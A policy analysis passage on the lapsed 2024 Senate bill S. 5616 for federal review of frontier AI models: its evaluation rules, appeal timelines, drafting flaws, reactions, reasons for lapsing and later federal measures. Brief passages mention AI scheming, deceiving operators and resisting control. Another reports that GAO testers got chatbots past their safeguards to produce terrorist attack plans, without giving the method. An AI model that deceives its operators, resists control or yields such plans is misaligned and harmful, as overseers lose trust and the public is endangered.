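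The baseline would exclude covered models already on the market. Suppose one company releases a model that gives an attacker a little help, and a rival then seeks approval for one that gives the same help. The second model would show the same increase over the baseline as the first, although releasing it would add little to what attackers could already get. This rule has the advantage that companies could not cite each small increase as grounds for allowing the next one.

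The senators also did not specify who the "person" is or how to measure an increase. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of making a pathogen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and a trained virologist's from 10 percent to 12 percent. The beginner's chance triples while the virologist's grows by only a fifth, but the virologist's increase of two percentage points is a hundred times the beginner's. Which result is worse depends on how many beginners and how many virologists might want to try. The Under Secretary would have had to judge that when designing the evaluation.

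Exceeding the baseline would not have led automatically to a prohibition. The bill used the baseline only in the rules for designing the evaluation, while the final decision depended on whether the company had "sufficiently mitigated" the risk. The bill thus kept the framework's undefined word "sufficient", but it would have required the Under Secretary to write the rubrics down and send them to Congress within a year.

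#### The longest path

If the Under Secretary prohibited a model, its developer could ask for a second review, which the Under Secretary would have to carry out and prioritize. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The table shows the longest sequence for one application, assuming the Under Secretary accepts the developer's notice on 1 March.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Latest date in the example |
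|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary's review | 90 | 90 | 30 May |
| Notice of the result | 5 | 95 | 4 June |
| Second review | 90 | 185 | 2 September |
| Notice of the result | 5 | 190 | 7 September |
| Appeal to the Secretary | 90 | 280 | 6 December |

The total of 280 days is more than twice the 120 days that a CFIUS case can take if it goes through every stage. It also leaves out the time the company takes to respond, and in practice the company would need time to improve the model before a second review. The first 90 days begin only when the Under Secretary accepts the notice. An official who considered the notice incomplete could delay the start, and the bill sets no limit on that delay.

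Most cases would probably end much sooner. The Under Secretary might not open a review, and a company could appeal without going through a second review. A direct appeal would end after 185 days at most (90 + 5 + 90). But if officials chose not to review a company's model, the company might never hear from them, because they only have to announce the results of reviews they have opened. It would know it was safe only after 95 days, when the deadlines for both a review and a notice had passed.

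The Secretary could confirm or change a prohibition "as the Secretary considers appropriate", which sets no legal standard. Only a developer with a prohibited model could appeal, so neither another agency nor the public could challenge a decision to allow a model. A developer that lost its appeal could presumably sue under general administrative law, though the bill does not provide for this.

### What changed between April and December

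The table compares the framework, in the copy posted by the U.S. Senate, with the December bill.

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four and radiological |
| Covered models | Future models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or intended for a listed field | The same threshold and somewhat broader fields; the model must be accessible to US users |
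| Changes to the threshold | Regular reevaluation, by nobody in particular | Commerce recommends changes to Congress at least every two years |
| Oversight | Four candidate bodies | Safety Review Office in Commerce |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight entity | No notice |
| During development | Safeguards and cybersecurity required; reports only suggested | Red-teaming and cybersecurity standards and reports required |
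| Customer vetting | Large buyers and renters of computing hardware, especially foreign ones | Foreign buyers and renters only, whatever the amount |
| Hardware reports | Sellers and renters report large purchases or usage | Owners report where large data centers are and who owns them |
| Release | License required | Evaluation and notice required; the Under Secretary may prohibit release |
| Breadth of release | License tiers | No tiers |
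| Time limit for a decision | None | 90 days for each review |
| Appeal | None | Second review and appeal to the Secretary |
| Penalties | None | Prison for up to 10 years; fines of up to $1 million a day |

#### From a license to a prohibition

The framework's release license was a form of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, quotes Senate testimony from two supporters of licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favored "licensing requirements", and Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, said "we need a licensing regime". The senators' December bill was therefore milder than what Altman had said he would support.

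The most important difference is that if officials did nothing, a company would have to keep waiting for a license under the framework but could go ahead under the bill, which required the Office to prohibit a model to stop it. If the Office had too few engineers and fell six months behind, the framework would leave developers bearing the cost of unreleased models, while the bill would expose the public to the risk of models released without review. Such a backlog was a realistic possibility with only $50 million authorized.

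The sponsors promised "a presumption of approval" in their summary, but the phrase does not appear in the bill. The bill would mostly have had that effect, because a model could go ahead if nobody reviewed it, and the government would have had to find a reason to stop it. But a presumption would normally also require an official to approve a model when the evidence was mixed, and nothing in the bill did so.

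#### The loss of the tiers

The framework would have let officials license a model for only some users, such as cybersecurity firms. The bill gives no such express power to the Under Secretary, who can either allow deployment or prohibit it.

An official might argue that the power to prohibit all deployment includes the power to prohibit some of it, such as downloads of the weights. The company would probably accept a partial ban if the alternative was no release at all. But the review covers whether the company has kept the model from producing dangerous outputs. Checking customers' identities does not change what a model produces, so a company could challenge conditions of that kind in court. The sponsors compared their review to CFIUS, but they left out CFIUS's power to approve a deal with conditions.

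#### Earlier warning

The senators also dropped the duty to notify the government before a training run. They partly made up for this by requiring developers to report on how they were following the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards. Such reporting had been the framework's most tentative suggestion. The Office's regulations would have set the deadlines for these reports. Because the definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", the Office could have required reports before a run began.

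Under the bill, the Under Secretary would issue these as "required standards", and developers would have to implement them. The sponsors' summary understates this, describing the standards as help for developers in identifying "best practices". The standards would cover only the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but would apply throughout development and training, including the selection of training data.

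#### Foreign customers

The framework would have required sellers of computing power to vet large customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons". The December bill limited the vetting to foreign persons. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to collect a foreign customer's name, IP address, place of use and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the business).

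The bill's know-your-customer duty is narrower than the framework's because it leaves out American customers, so a domestic terrorist group could rent a cluster without a check. It is also wider, because it has no minimum amount and the bill's definition of a cloud service includes ordinary storage and networking. A bakery in Toronto that rents a little server space for its website would have to identify its owners.

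It would also be fairly easy to avoid, because the bill counts any company organized under American law as a US person. A foreign group could set up an American subsidiary and rent through it, and the provider would not have to ask who owned the subsidiary. Providers would still need to tell foreign customers from American ones, so in practice they would have to ask everyone a few questions.

#### Penalties

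Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other violations, the Under Secretary would have to impose a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, with no minimum. The same maximum would apply to a cloud provider that failed to vet its customers and to an owner who failed to report a data center's location.

A year-long violation could lead to a fine of $365 million, more than three times the estimated cost of a training run at the threshold. The largest developers could probably afford this, but a start-up could not survive it. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law, and a court order might deter a rich company more than the fine.

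### Problems in the drafting

No agency applied the bill and no court interpreted it, so the readings below are inferences from its wording. Committees often correct problems in a bill's wording before a vote.

The most serious problem is that no provision expressly makes a developer wait between notifying the Under Secretary and deploying its model. The developer must evaluate the model and give notice, and nobody may deploy a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. But read literally, the bill would let the imaginary company send its notice in the morning and release the model that afternoon.

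The sponsors surely intended developers to wait, since they called the process a "pre-deployment review" and promised the Under Secretary a 90-day window. The Secretary of Commerce could also have closed the gap by requiring notice at least 95 days before release, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for the developer's duties. But the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" issue such rules. A prohibition issued after release could still cut off access to a model on the developer's own servers, but it would be of little use against a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

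A developer that never sent a notice would risk fines and a lawsuit from the Attorney General, but no prison sentence. The prison sentence applies only to prohibited models. The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, and can open a first review only after receiving a notice. A company that followed the process, received a prohibition and released the model anyway could therefore be punished more severely than one that skipped the process, because its executives could be jailed.

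The same rule prevents a later review. If researchers discovered a year after release that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the Under Secretary would have no clear way to reopen the case, because the 90 days would have passed and only a developer whose model was prohibited can ask for a second review. This resembles the safe harbor that CFIUS gives to cleared deals.

#### What counts as deployment

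The bill defines "deploy" as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company that used a model only among its own employees would not need to evaluate it under the bill or notify anyone. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that whether the European Union's AI Act applies to such internal use is an open question. The December bill leaves much less doubt that internal use falls outside its review. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have needed a review. Developers would still have had to follow the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards during internal use.

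Supplying a model to the armed forces would count as deployment, because the bill has no exemption for government customers. Giving outside experts access for safety tests might count too, in which case a company would have to complete the government's evaluation before those experts could test the model.

The phrase about custody could also be read to exclude most commercial AI products, which would defeat the bill's purpose. When people use a chatbot over the internet, the model stays on the developer's servers and so arguably in the developer's custody. Only downloads and sales of the model itself would then count as deployments. The sponsors cannot have meant this, and a court would probably have rejected it, but a careful drafter would have ruled it out.

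The definition of a covered model raises a similar puzzle, because the model must be "accessible to users in the United States". A model awaiting release has no outside users, so it is not obviously covered when the review should take place. If the company's own employees count as users, the problem disappears for companies based in the United States. The condition would also cover foreign models that Americans can use, but it would exempt an American model offered only to customers abroad. That exemption is surprising in a bill about foreign adversaries.

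#### Open-source models

The definition of "deploy" explicitly includes releasing an open-source model, so a developer would have to evaluate the model and give notice before publishing its weights. The test would be no stricter than for a developer that kept the weights private, although anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The rubrics cover whether a model "has incorporated sufficient safeguards", much as the framework did. An Under Secretary could have had the evaluation include attempts to remove the safeguards, but the bill does not require this.

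The bill also defined anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a "developer". This would have covered some improvements made after the main training run, which the framework did not clearly address. It would also have burdened small users. A university laboratory that downloaded an open model above the threshold, adapted it for medical questions and shared the result would have had to run the government's evaluation and notify the Under Secretary. The laboratory would also have had to follow cybersecurity standards meant to protect the weights, even though the original weights were already public.

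A website that only hosted copies of a model would not be a developer. If the Under Secretary prohibited an open model after its release, the developer would have to stop distributing it, but the website could apparently keep hosting it.

#### Changing the definition

Commerce would have recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on what models could do in the five areas of risk. That is a better basis than training computation alone. But Commerce could not carry out its recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold would have stayed until Congress passed another law. MIRI originally estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls to an eighth in two years.

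The bill is unclear on this point, because the threshold applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on recommendations, as if a recommendation could override it. Smaller errors suggest the senators' staff were in a hurry. The definition of "Executive agency" cites section 1015 of title 5 of the US Code, but the standard definition is in section 105. The paragraph on appeals refers to a "clause (i)" that does not exist.

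### Reactions to the bill

Groups that had wanted rules on catastrophic risks welcomed the bill immediately. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the bill "a major step forward". Carson described it as the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI and as a launchpad for the next Congress. MacKenzie also cited polling in which 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization.

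MacKenzie overstated the bill's scope in writing that it would guard against both misuse and "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The provision closest to addressing misalignment is the definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But that definition, like the evaluation, is limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A test might reveal that a model hacks computers without instructions, since that is a cyber risk, but officials could not have required developers to test more generally for whether a model would deceive its operators or resist control.

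In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe also praised the bill, saying it would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He liked its combination of a 90-day deadline and heavy penalties, and singled out its know-your-customer rules for sellers of advanced hardware. He conceded that the bill had come too late to pass in that Congress and called it a blueprint for 2025.

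Green-Lowe's praise depended partly on provisions that are weaker or less certain than he suggested. He listed the presumption of approval among the bill's features and described a team of 50 technical experts reviewing models. The bill allows up to 50 specially hired employees but does not require that many, and they need not be technical experts. His claim about cost is plausible for a developer that officials choose not to review, but much less plausible for one that spends 280 days trying to overturn a prohibition or for a small laboratory that becomes a "developer" by fine-tuning someone else's model.

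Trade press coverage was brief and relied on the sponsors' announcement. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* repeated the announcement's description of the new office nearly word for word. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* also reported the presumption of approval, but it mistakenly said developers would have to test their systems before "development" rather than before deployment. The mistake matters to a company deciding whether to start an expensive training run, because the senators had just removed the only duty that would have applied at that point.

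#### Critics

No company, trade association or think tank appears to have published a criticism of S. 5616 itself. Opponents had little reason to criticize a bill introduced in the last weeks of a Congress. The closest objections come from arguments about other proposals.

After Sam Altman supported licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. It argued that requiring a license to build AI products would undermine innovation, impose compliance costs that protect large companies from competitors, and help China catch up. The senators' December changes partly meet these objections. The bill dropped the license and stated that new requirements should neither bar new entrants nor cause the country to lose its lead. But compliance costs remained, and the broad definition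 of fine-tuning could have raised them for small developers.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, later made an objection that applies more directly. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quoted him calling Hawley's 2025 bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The Under Secretary's power to prohibit deployment would also be a veto, although it would come with a deadline, an explanation and an appeal, and could be used only for five kinds of risk. Those limits would make it harder to abuse but would not remove Ball's concern, because the official applying the word "sufficiently" and the Secretary hearing the appeal would both answer to the President.

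## Why the bill lapsed

Romney introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate. Nothing more seems to have happened to it. The *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* entry in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills lists the introduction as the only action. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after the bill was introduced. To revive a lapsed bill, a member has to reintroduce it under a new number and restart the process.

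No member of Congress appears to have reintroduced the bill, S. 5616. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August 2026, summarizes more than 30 active bills that would restrict AI developers and deployers, and none is a new version of S. 5616. Steptoe warns that its list is selective, so the bill's absence is good evidence but not proof. It is unclear whether anyone offered the text as an amendment to a defense or spending bill in 2025 or 2026.

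The senators introduced the bill fifteen days before that Congress ended, with Christmas in between, which is enough to explain why it lapsed. It is less clear why they introduced it so late and why nobody reintroduced it.

### The last weeks of the Congress

By mid-December, the bill could realistically have become law only as part of legislation that Congress had to pass anyway. The main candidate was the annual defense bill, which was expected to be the last bill that could carry AI legislation in that Congress, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2025). The armed services committees released the defense bill's final text on 7 December, twelve days before Romney introduced S. 5616, and Congress passed it on 18 December. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described its AI provisions as the first that the 118th Congress had passed, and probably the only ones.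 The provisions required defense agencies to run pilot programs and adopt AI, but did little to regulate it.

The other bill that could have carried the proposal was a year-end spending package. On 19 December, the day Romney introduced his bill, House Republicans presented a second version of the package without the AI measures that had been in the first, according to Axios (2024). The sponsors had therefore missed both chances by the time the bill was introduced.

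### Whether an earlier bill would have passed

The senators took 247 days to turn their framework into a bill. Romney said the drafting had taken several months, but none of the sponsors explained why it took that long. Blumenthal and Hawley were slower. After missing his target of the end of 2023, Blumenthal told Axios in June 2024 that their proposal would probably come in the next couple of months, but they did not introduce a bill until 2025.

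Two milder AI bills suggest what an earlier start might have achieved. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 18 April 2024, two days after the framework came out. The Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July, and it reached the full Senate's calendar on 18 December, according to Congress Docket's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. It would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent and supported voluntary standards. The bill lapsed, although Young said nobody had ever raised a substantive objection to it.

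The second was a bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who was about to become Senate majority leader. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists seven other sponsors, and the eight were evenly split between the parties. The Commerce Committee sent it to the full Senate on 18 December, but it lapsed too.

S. 5616 proposed much more than the Cantwell–Young bill, including compulsory testing and a power to prohibit a model's release. If the senators had introduced it in May 2024, it might have received a hearing, and possibly a committee vote. It would also have been available for the package of 93 amendments to the defense bill that Reed, as chair of the Armed Services Committee, and his Republican counterpart, Roger Wicker, filed in September. That package included AI measures (Akin, *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package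 with AI Provisions*, 2024), and Reed would have been unusually well placed to advocate for S. 5616. But other senators tried to add AI bills with wider support to the defense bill that autumn, and most of those attempts failed. Introducing S. 5616 earlier would probably have moved it further, but not made it law.

### The election and Ted Cruz

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. A week after the vote, Axios counted 24 legislative days left in the year and reported that Republicans had little reason to bargain when they could wait until they were in control. In December, Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, but Axios separately reported that a few Republican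 senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, had kept AI measures out of must-pass bills.

Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, where S. 5616 had been referred. He objected even to the Cantwell–Young bill, which he saw as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee in 2024, he proposed replacing its entire text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order on AI and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. As chair from January 2025, he could largely decide which bills the committee considered.

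His own plans favoured less federal regulation of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), records that he announced a framework with five aims at a hearing on 10 September 2025. One aim was to stop harmful uses of AI, and his examples were fraud and scams, especially against older people. He did not mention biological or chemical weapons. He also announced the SANDBOX Act, which would let an AI company ask the government for a two-year waiver or modification of a federal rule it found obstructive.

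Cruz is therefore a convincing explanation for why the bill would have struggled in 2025. If Democrats had kept the Senate, Cantwell would probably have remained chair, and a hearing would have been much more likely. But the bill would still have had to pass the House. In June 2024, a person who had attended a meeting of House Republican leaders told Axios that the leaders would not support AI bills that created agencies, required licenses or placed burdens on new developers. Young, one of the four senators who had received the April letter, said he agreed with the House majority leader that there should be no new agency and "no heavy-handed licensing regime".

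The sponsors may have dropped the license and put their office in an existing department to answer such objections, although none of them said so. The bill would still have placed new burdens on developers. A Democratic Senate would have given it a better chance of a committee vote, but not a much better chance of becoming law.

Cruz did not remain opposed to all AI legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (September 2026) named him alongside Thune and Amy Klobuchar in connection with a revived AI safety bill. Thune was by then the majority leader, and none of the sponsors of S. 5616 had comparable influence over Cruz.

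### Romney's departure

Romney announced in September 2023 that he would not seek another term, and he left the Senate on 3 January 2025. His departure left the bill without its lead sponsor, the Republican who had spoken most often in public about its subject.

The bill could still have been reintroduced after Romney left, because four of its five sponsors stayed in the Senate. Moran was in some ways better placed than Romney had been, because he now belonged to the majority and the committee's list of members for 2025 includes him but not Reed, King or Hassan. He could have introduced the same text in January and argued for it from inside the committee. However, Cruz would still have been the chair, and Moran would have had to promote a Biden-era idea in the first weeks of a Republican administration. If Romney had stayed, someone would probably have reintroduced the bill, but it would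 have faced the same obstacles.

John Curtis, who took Romney's seat, also joined the Commerce Committee. He has led or co-led bills on children's use of chatbots and on labels for AI-generated content, according to Steptoe, but neither concerns weapons.

#### A bill for the next Congress

Romney's departure may explain why the bill was introduced in December better than it explains why the bill failed. If the sponsors wanted to influence the 119th Congress, they could have waited two weeks and introduced a bill that could remain pending for two years. But Romney would no longer have been a senator, so December was his last chance to sponsor it.

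Several statements fit the view that the sponsors intended the bill as a marker, a text that sets out a position for later negotiations. Romney told Roll Call in June that a law was unlikely that year, and in December he called the bill a "starting point for discussion", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. Supporters such as the Center for AI Policy also looked to the next Congress. In MacKenzie's announcement, Brad Carson followed his "launchpad" remark by saying that Congress could not put off AI risk until the last minute, as it does with government funding, although the bill itself was not introduced until 19 December.

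None of the sponsors said they had timed the bill to put a proposal on record for the next Congress, and Reed, Moran, King and Hassan did not mention that Congress in their published remarks. The staff may simply have finished late and filed the bill before the deadline, which would be consistent with the errors in the text. Both explanations could be true, since senators who knew it was too late to pass the bill could still have wanted the proposal on record.

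The remaining sponsors do not seem to have reintroduced the bill after Romney left the Senate, and he was no longer there to persuade them. Most likely, he wanted a finished text on the record before he left, and the others put their effort elsewhere once they saw who controlled the committee and the White House.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, 17 days after the bill lapsed, so the revocation cannot have caused the lapse, though it could have affected the chances of a new bill.

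Revoking the order removed the legal basis of the reporting system that the senators had wanted to make permanent. Congress could still legally have passed S. 5616, because the bill's definitions and reporting rules did not depend on the order. An office set up under the bill could have written new procedures, but it would have had no existing reporting program to build on.

The revocation also strengthened one argument for legislation, because after 20 January the government could no longer get information through the order. While the order was in force, a senator could say that Congress could wait because the government already received the most important information.

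Biden's executive order on AI probably hurt the bill politically more than it helped. Trump's campaign platform had promised to repeal the order, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, and many Republicans associated AI oversight with Biden. At the September 2025 hearing, Ted Budd of North Carolina said many had feared that the order was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach" that would suffocate start-ups. The bill had the same threshold and called for similar reports, so it would have been easy to attack in the same terms. Still, the bill would probably not have advanced even if the order had stayed in place, because the committee's chair and the views of House leaders would have been the same.

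### The new administration's policy

The order's revocation was part of a wider change in AI policy. In July 2025, the administration published an AI Action Plan, which Cruz praised for the idea that government should "enable, not inhibit" the development and use of AI. A president with that policy might well have vetoed a bill that let an official prohibit a model's release, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Republicans who privately liked the bill therefore had little to gain from supporting it in 2025.

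This explanation is weaker for 2026. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before giving "trusted partners" access to them, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The review was voluntary, but the administration had accepted one of the senators' main ideas, that officials should see a dangerous model before its release. Trump might still have rejected a compulsory review, but by mid-2026 a sponsor could have presented S. 5616 as a way to give the president's own policy a basis in law. None of the original sponsors appears to have tried.

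A friendlier White House in 2025 would have improved the bill's chances more than any other single change, because many Republicans in Congress followed the president's lead. This is an inference from the party's general behavior. No source records a Republican saying they would have supported S. 5616 under a different president.

### Industry opposition

IBM and others had argued against licensing in 2024, using arguments similar to those of House Republicans. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the software company Palantir who supported Trump's campaign, told Axios that House Republicans understood that having to ask the government for permission would inevitably slow AI development. It is hard to tell whether companies persuaded House Republicans or the two groups already agreed.

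The Cantwell–Young bill failed despite support from industry and some Republicans, which suggests that industry opposition was not decisive for S. 5616. NOTUS reported that Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations wrote to Congress in October 2024 in support of making the AI Safety Institute permanent. Mike Rounds, a Republican member of Schumer's working group, joined the Senate bill as a sponsor, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was "very optimistic" about the House version, which he had co-sponsored. If companies had dropped their objections to S. 5616, it would at best have been in the same position as the Cantwell–Young bill.

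Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House AI task force, offered a simpler explanation. He told NOTUS that Republicans would never support anything that might cost money or that someone could portray as regulation. Foster was a political opponent, and several Republicans did support the institute. But both objections would have applied to S. 5616, which would have authorized $50 million and was plainly regulation.

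### The remaining sponsors after 2024

Hassan's later work on AI misuse is the best documented. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, to find out how people could use commercially available AI maliciously. GAO's investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), all four produced plans for terrorist attacks in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans involved a bomb, and the other two involved using drones or firearms against the electricity grid. One chatbot at first refused to give details, but the investigators got around its safeguards.

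GAO said the details were not new and many were available online, much as RAND had found with the chatbots of 2023. It also said the chatbots took hours to produce plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months, and could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Hassan concluded that Congress had to act immediately. But the bill she had sponsored would not have covered these cases, because its five risks did not include attacks with conventional explosives or firearms.

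Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has said one of her first hearings will be on AI risks and ways to improve safety. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee when the majority changes.

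Less is known about what Reed, Jerry Moran and King did on frontier AI after 2024. Steptoe's tracker lists none of them as a lead sponsor of a bill on AI developers. (The Moran who sponsored bills on AI incident reports and shutdown powers is Nathaniel Moran, a House Republican from Texas.) For most bills, the tracker lists only one or two sponsors in each chamber, so it would miss a senator who joined someone else's bill. It would also miss work on defense and intelligence legislation, where the three had done much of their earlier national security work.

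## Federal power over model releases in 2025 and 2026

When S. 5616 lapsed, Congress had not decided who should judge a frontier model or whether that official could stop its release. Over the next two years, lawmakers and AI companies proposed everything from a compulsory test with no pass mark to a ban on the most capable systems. The Trump administration promised not to license models, then used export controls in a way that took two off the market. None of the later sponsors seems to have credited the framework, although one bill repeats some of S. 5616's wording.

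### The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation program

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licensing AI companies. They took a different approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program to test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it was general-purpose. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

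Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which had been the maximum in S. 5616.

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test the system and send the developer a formal report on its risks, but the system would not have to meet any standard. A developer could release a model even if it had given testers workable instructions for a nerve agent. The department would therefore have less power than Dean Ball implied when he called the bill a federal veto point. The closest thing to a veto is in the word "participate", which the bill does not define. Because the tests have no deadline, an official might argue that a developer had not participated until they ended. That reading would let the department delay a release but not refuse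 it.

A bad result has no direct consequence for the developer, so the bill could cover more risks than the framework without adding many grounds for refusal. The tests would cover weapons misuse and threats to critical infrastructure, but also loss of control, damage to civil liberties and labor markets, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its operators. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal were in effect postponing the decision about licenses until the government had test results. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalization, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

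The bill defines "deploy" in almost the same words as S. 5616, so it has the same ambiguity about chatbots that never leave the developer's "custody".

LegisLetter's bill tracker lists no action on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* after the Senate referred it to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, later included an evaluation program with the same section headings in a much longer draft, according to the table of contents in the U.S. Senate copy.

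### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The draft would write CAISI into law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

CAISI currently tests models before release under voluntary partnerships with developers. OpenAI cited these evaluations in a June policy blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates provision by provision. The House draft would make the center harder to abolish and give it many duties, including evaluating American and foreign systems, writing voluntary standards, and examining safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. For some of this work, the center would depend on public information, auditors'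 reports and what companies volunteered. The draft's table of contents has no section on stopping a release.

Federally licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would do much of the checking. The models they checked would not need a federal license. The draft also fixed a flaw in S. 5616 by stating that giving outsiders access to a model to assess it does not count as deployment.

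The draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models. This provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

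Khan pointed out a timing problem in OpenAI's blueprint that also applies to this draft. Congress can override state laws immediately, but CAISI and the auditors would need years to develop reliable tests. In the meantime, developers might face no working state or federal rules. Delaying the override would reduce this risk, but companies would have to deal with several sets of state rules for longer.

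### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version on 21 May. The final version cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the president reportedly rejected the May version after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but both versions ruled out a licensing requirement.

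Under the signed text of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". The test is classified and measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, has a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI.

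Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help it choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the arrangement as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that government access would begin 30 days before public release. The order puts it at "up to 30 days" before release to the trusted partners. Since those partners get the model before the public, the government could see it more than 30 days before a public launch.

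The administration presents all this as cooperation with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to advance innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. According to JURIST, the White House contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it called Biden's top-down approach. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for leaving companies free to release powerful systems.

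### Export controls and "de facto licensing"

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce applied the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off its models Fable and Mythos for everyone. Anthropic had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking abilities in April.

OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. It had planned an open launch but first released the model to a small group of partners "at the request of the US government", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it.

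These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The think tank argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its view, the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only.

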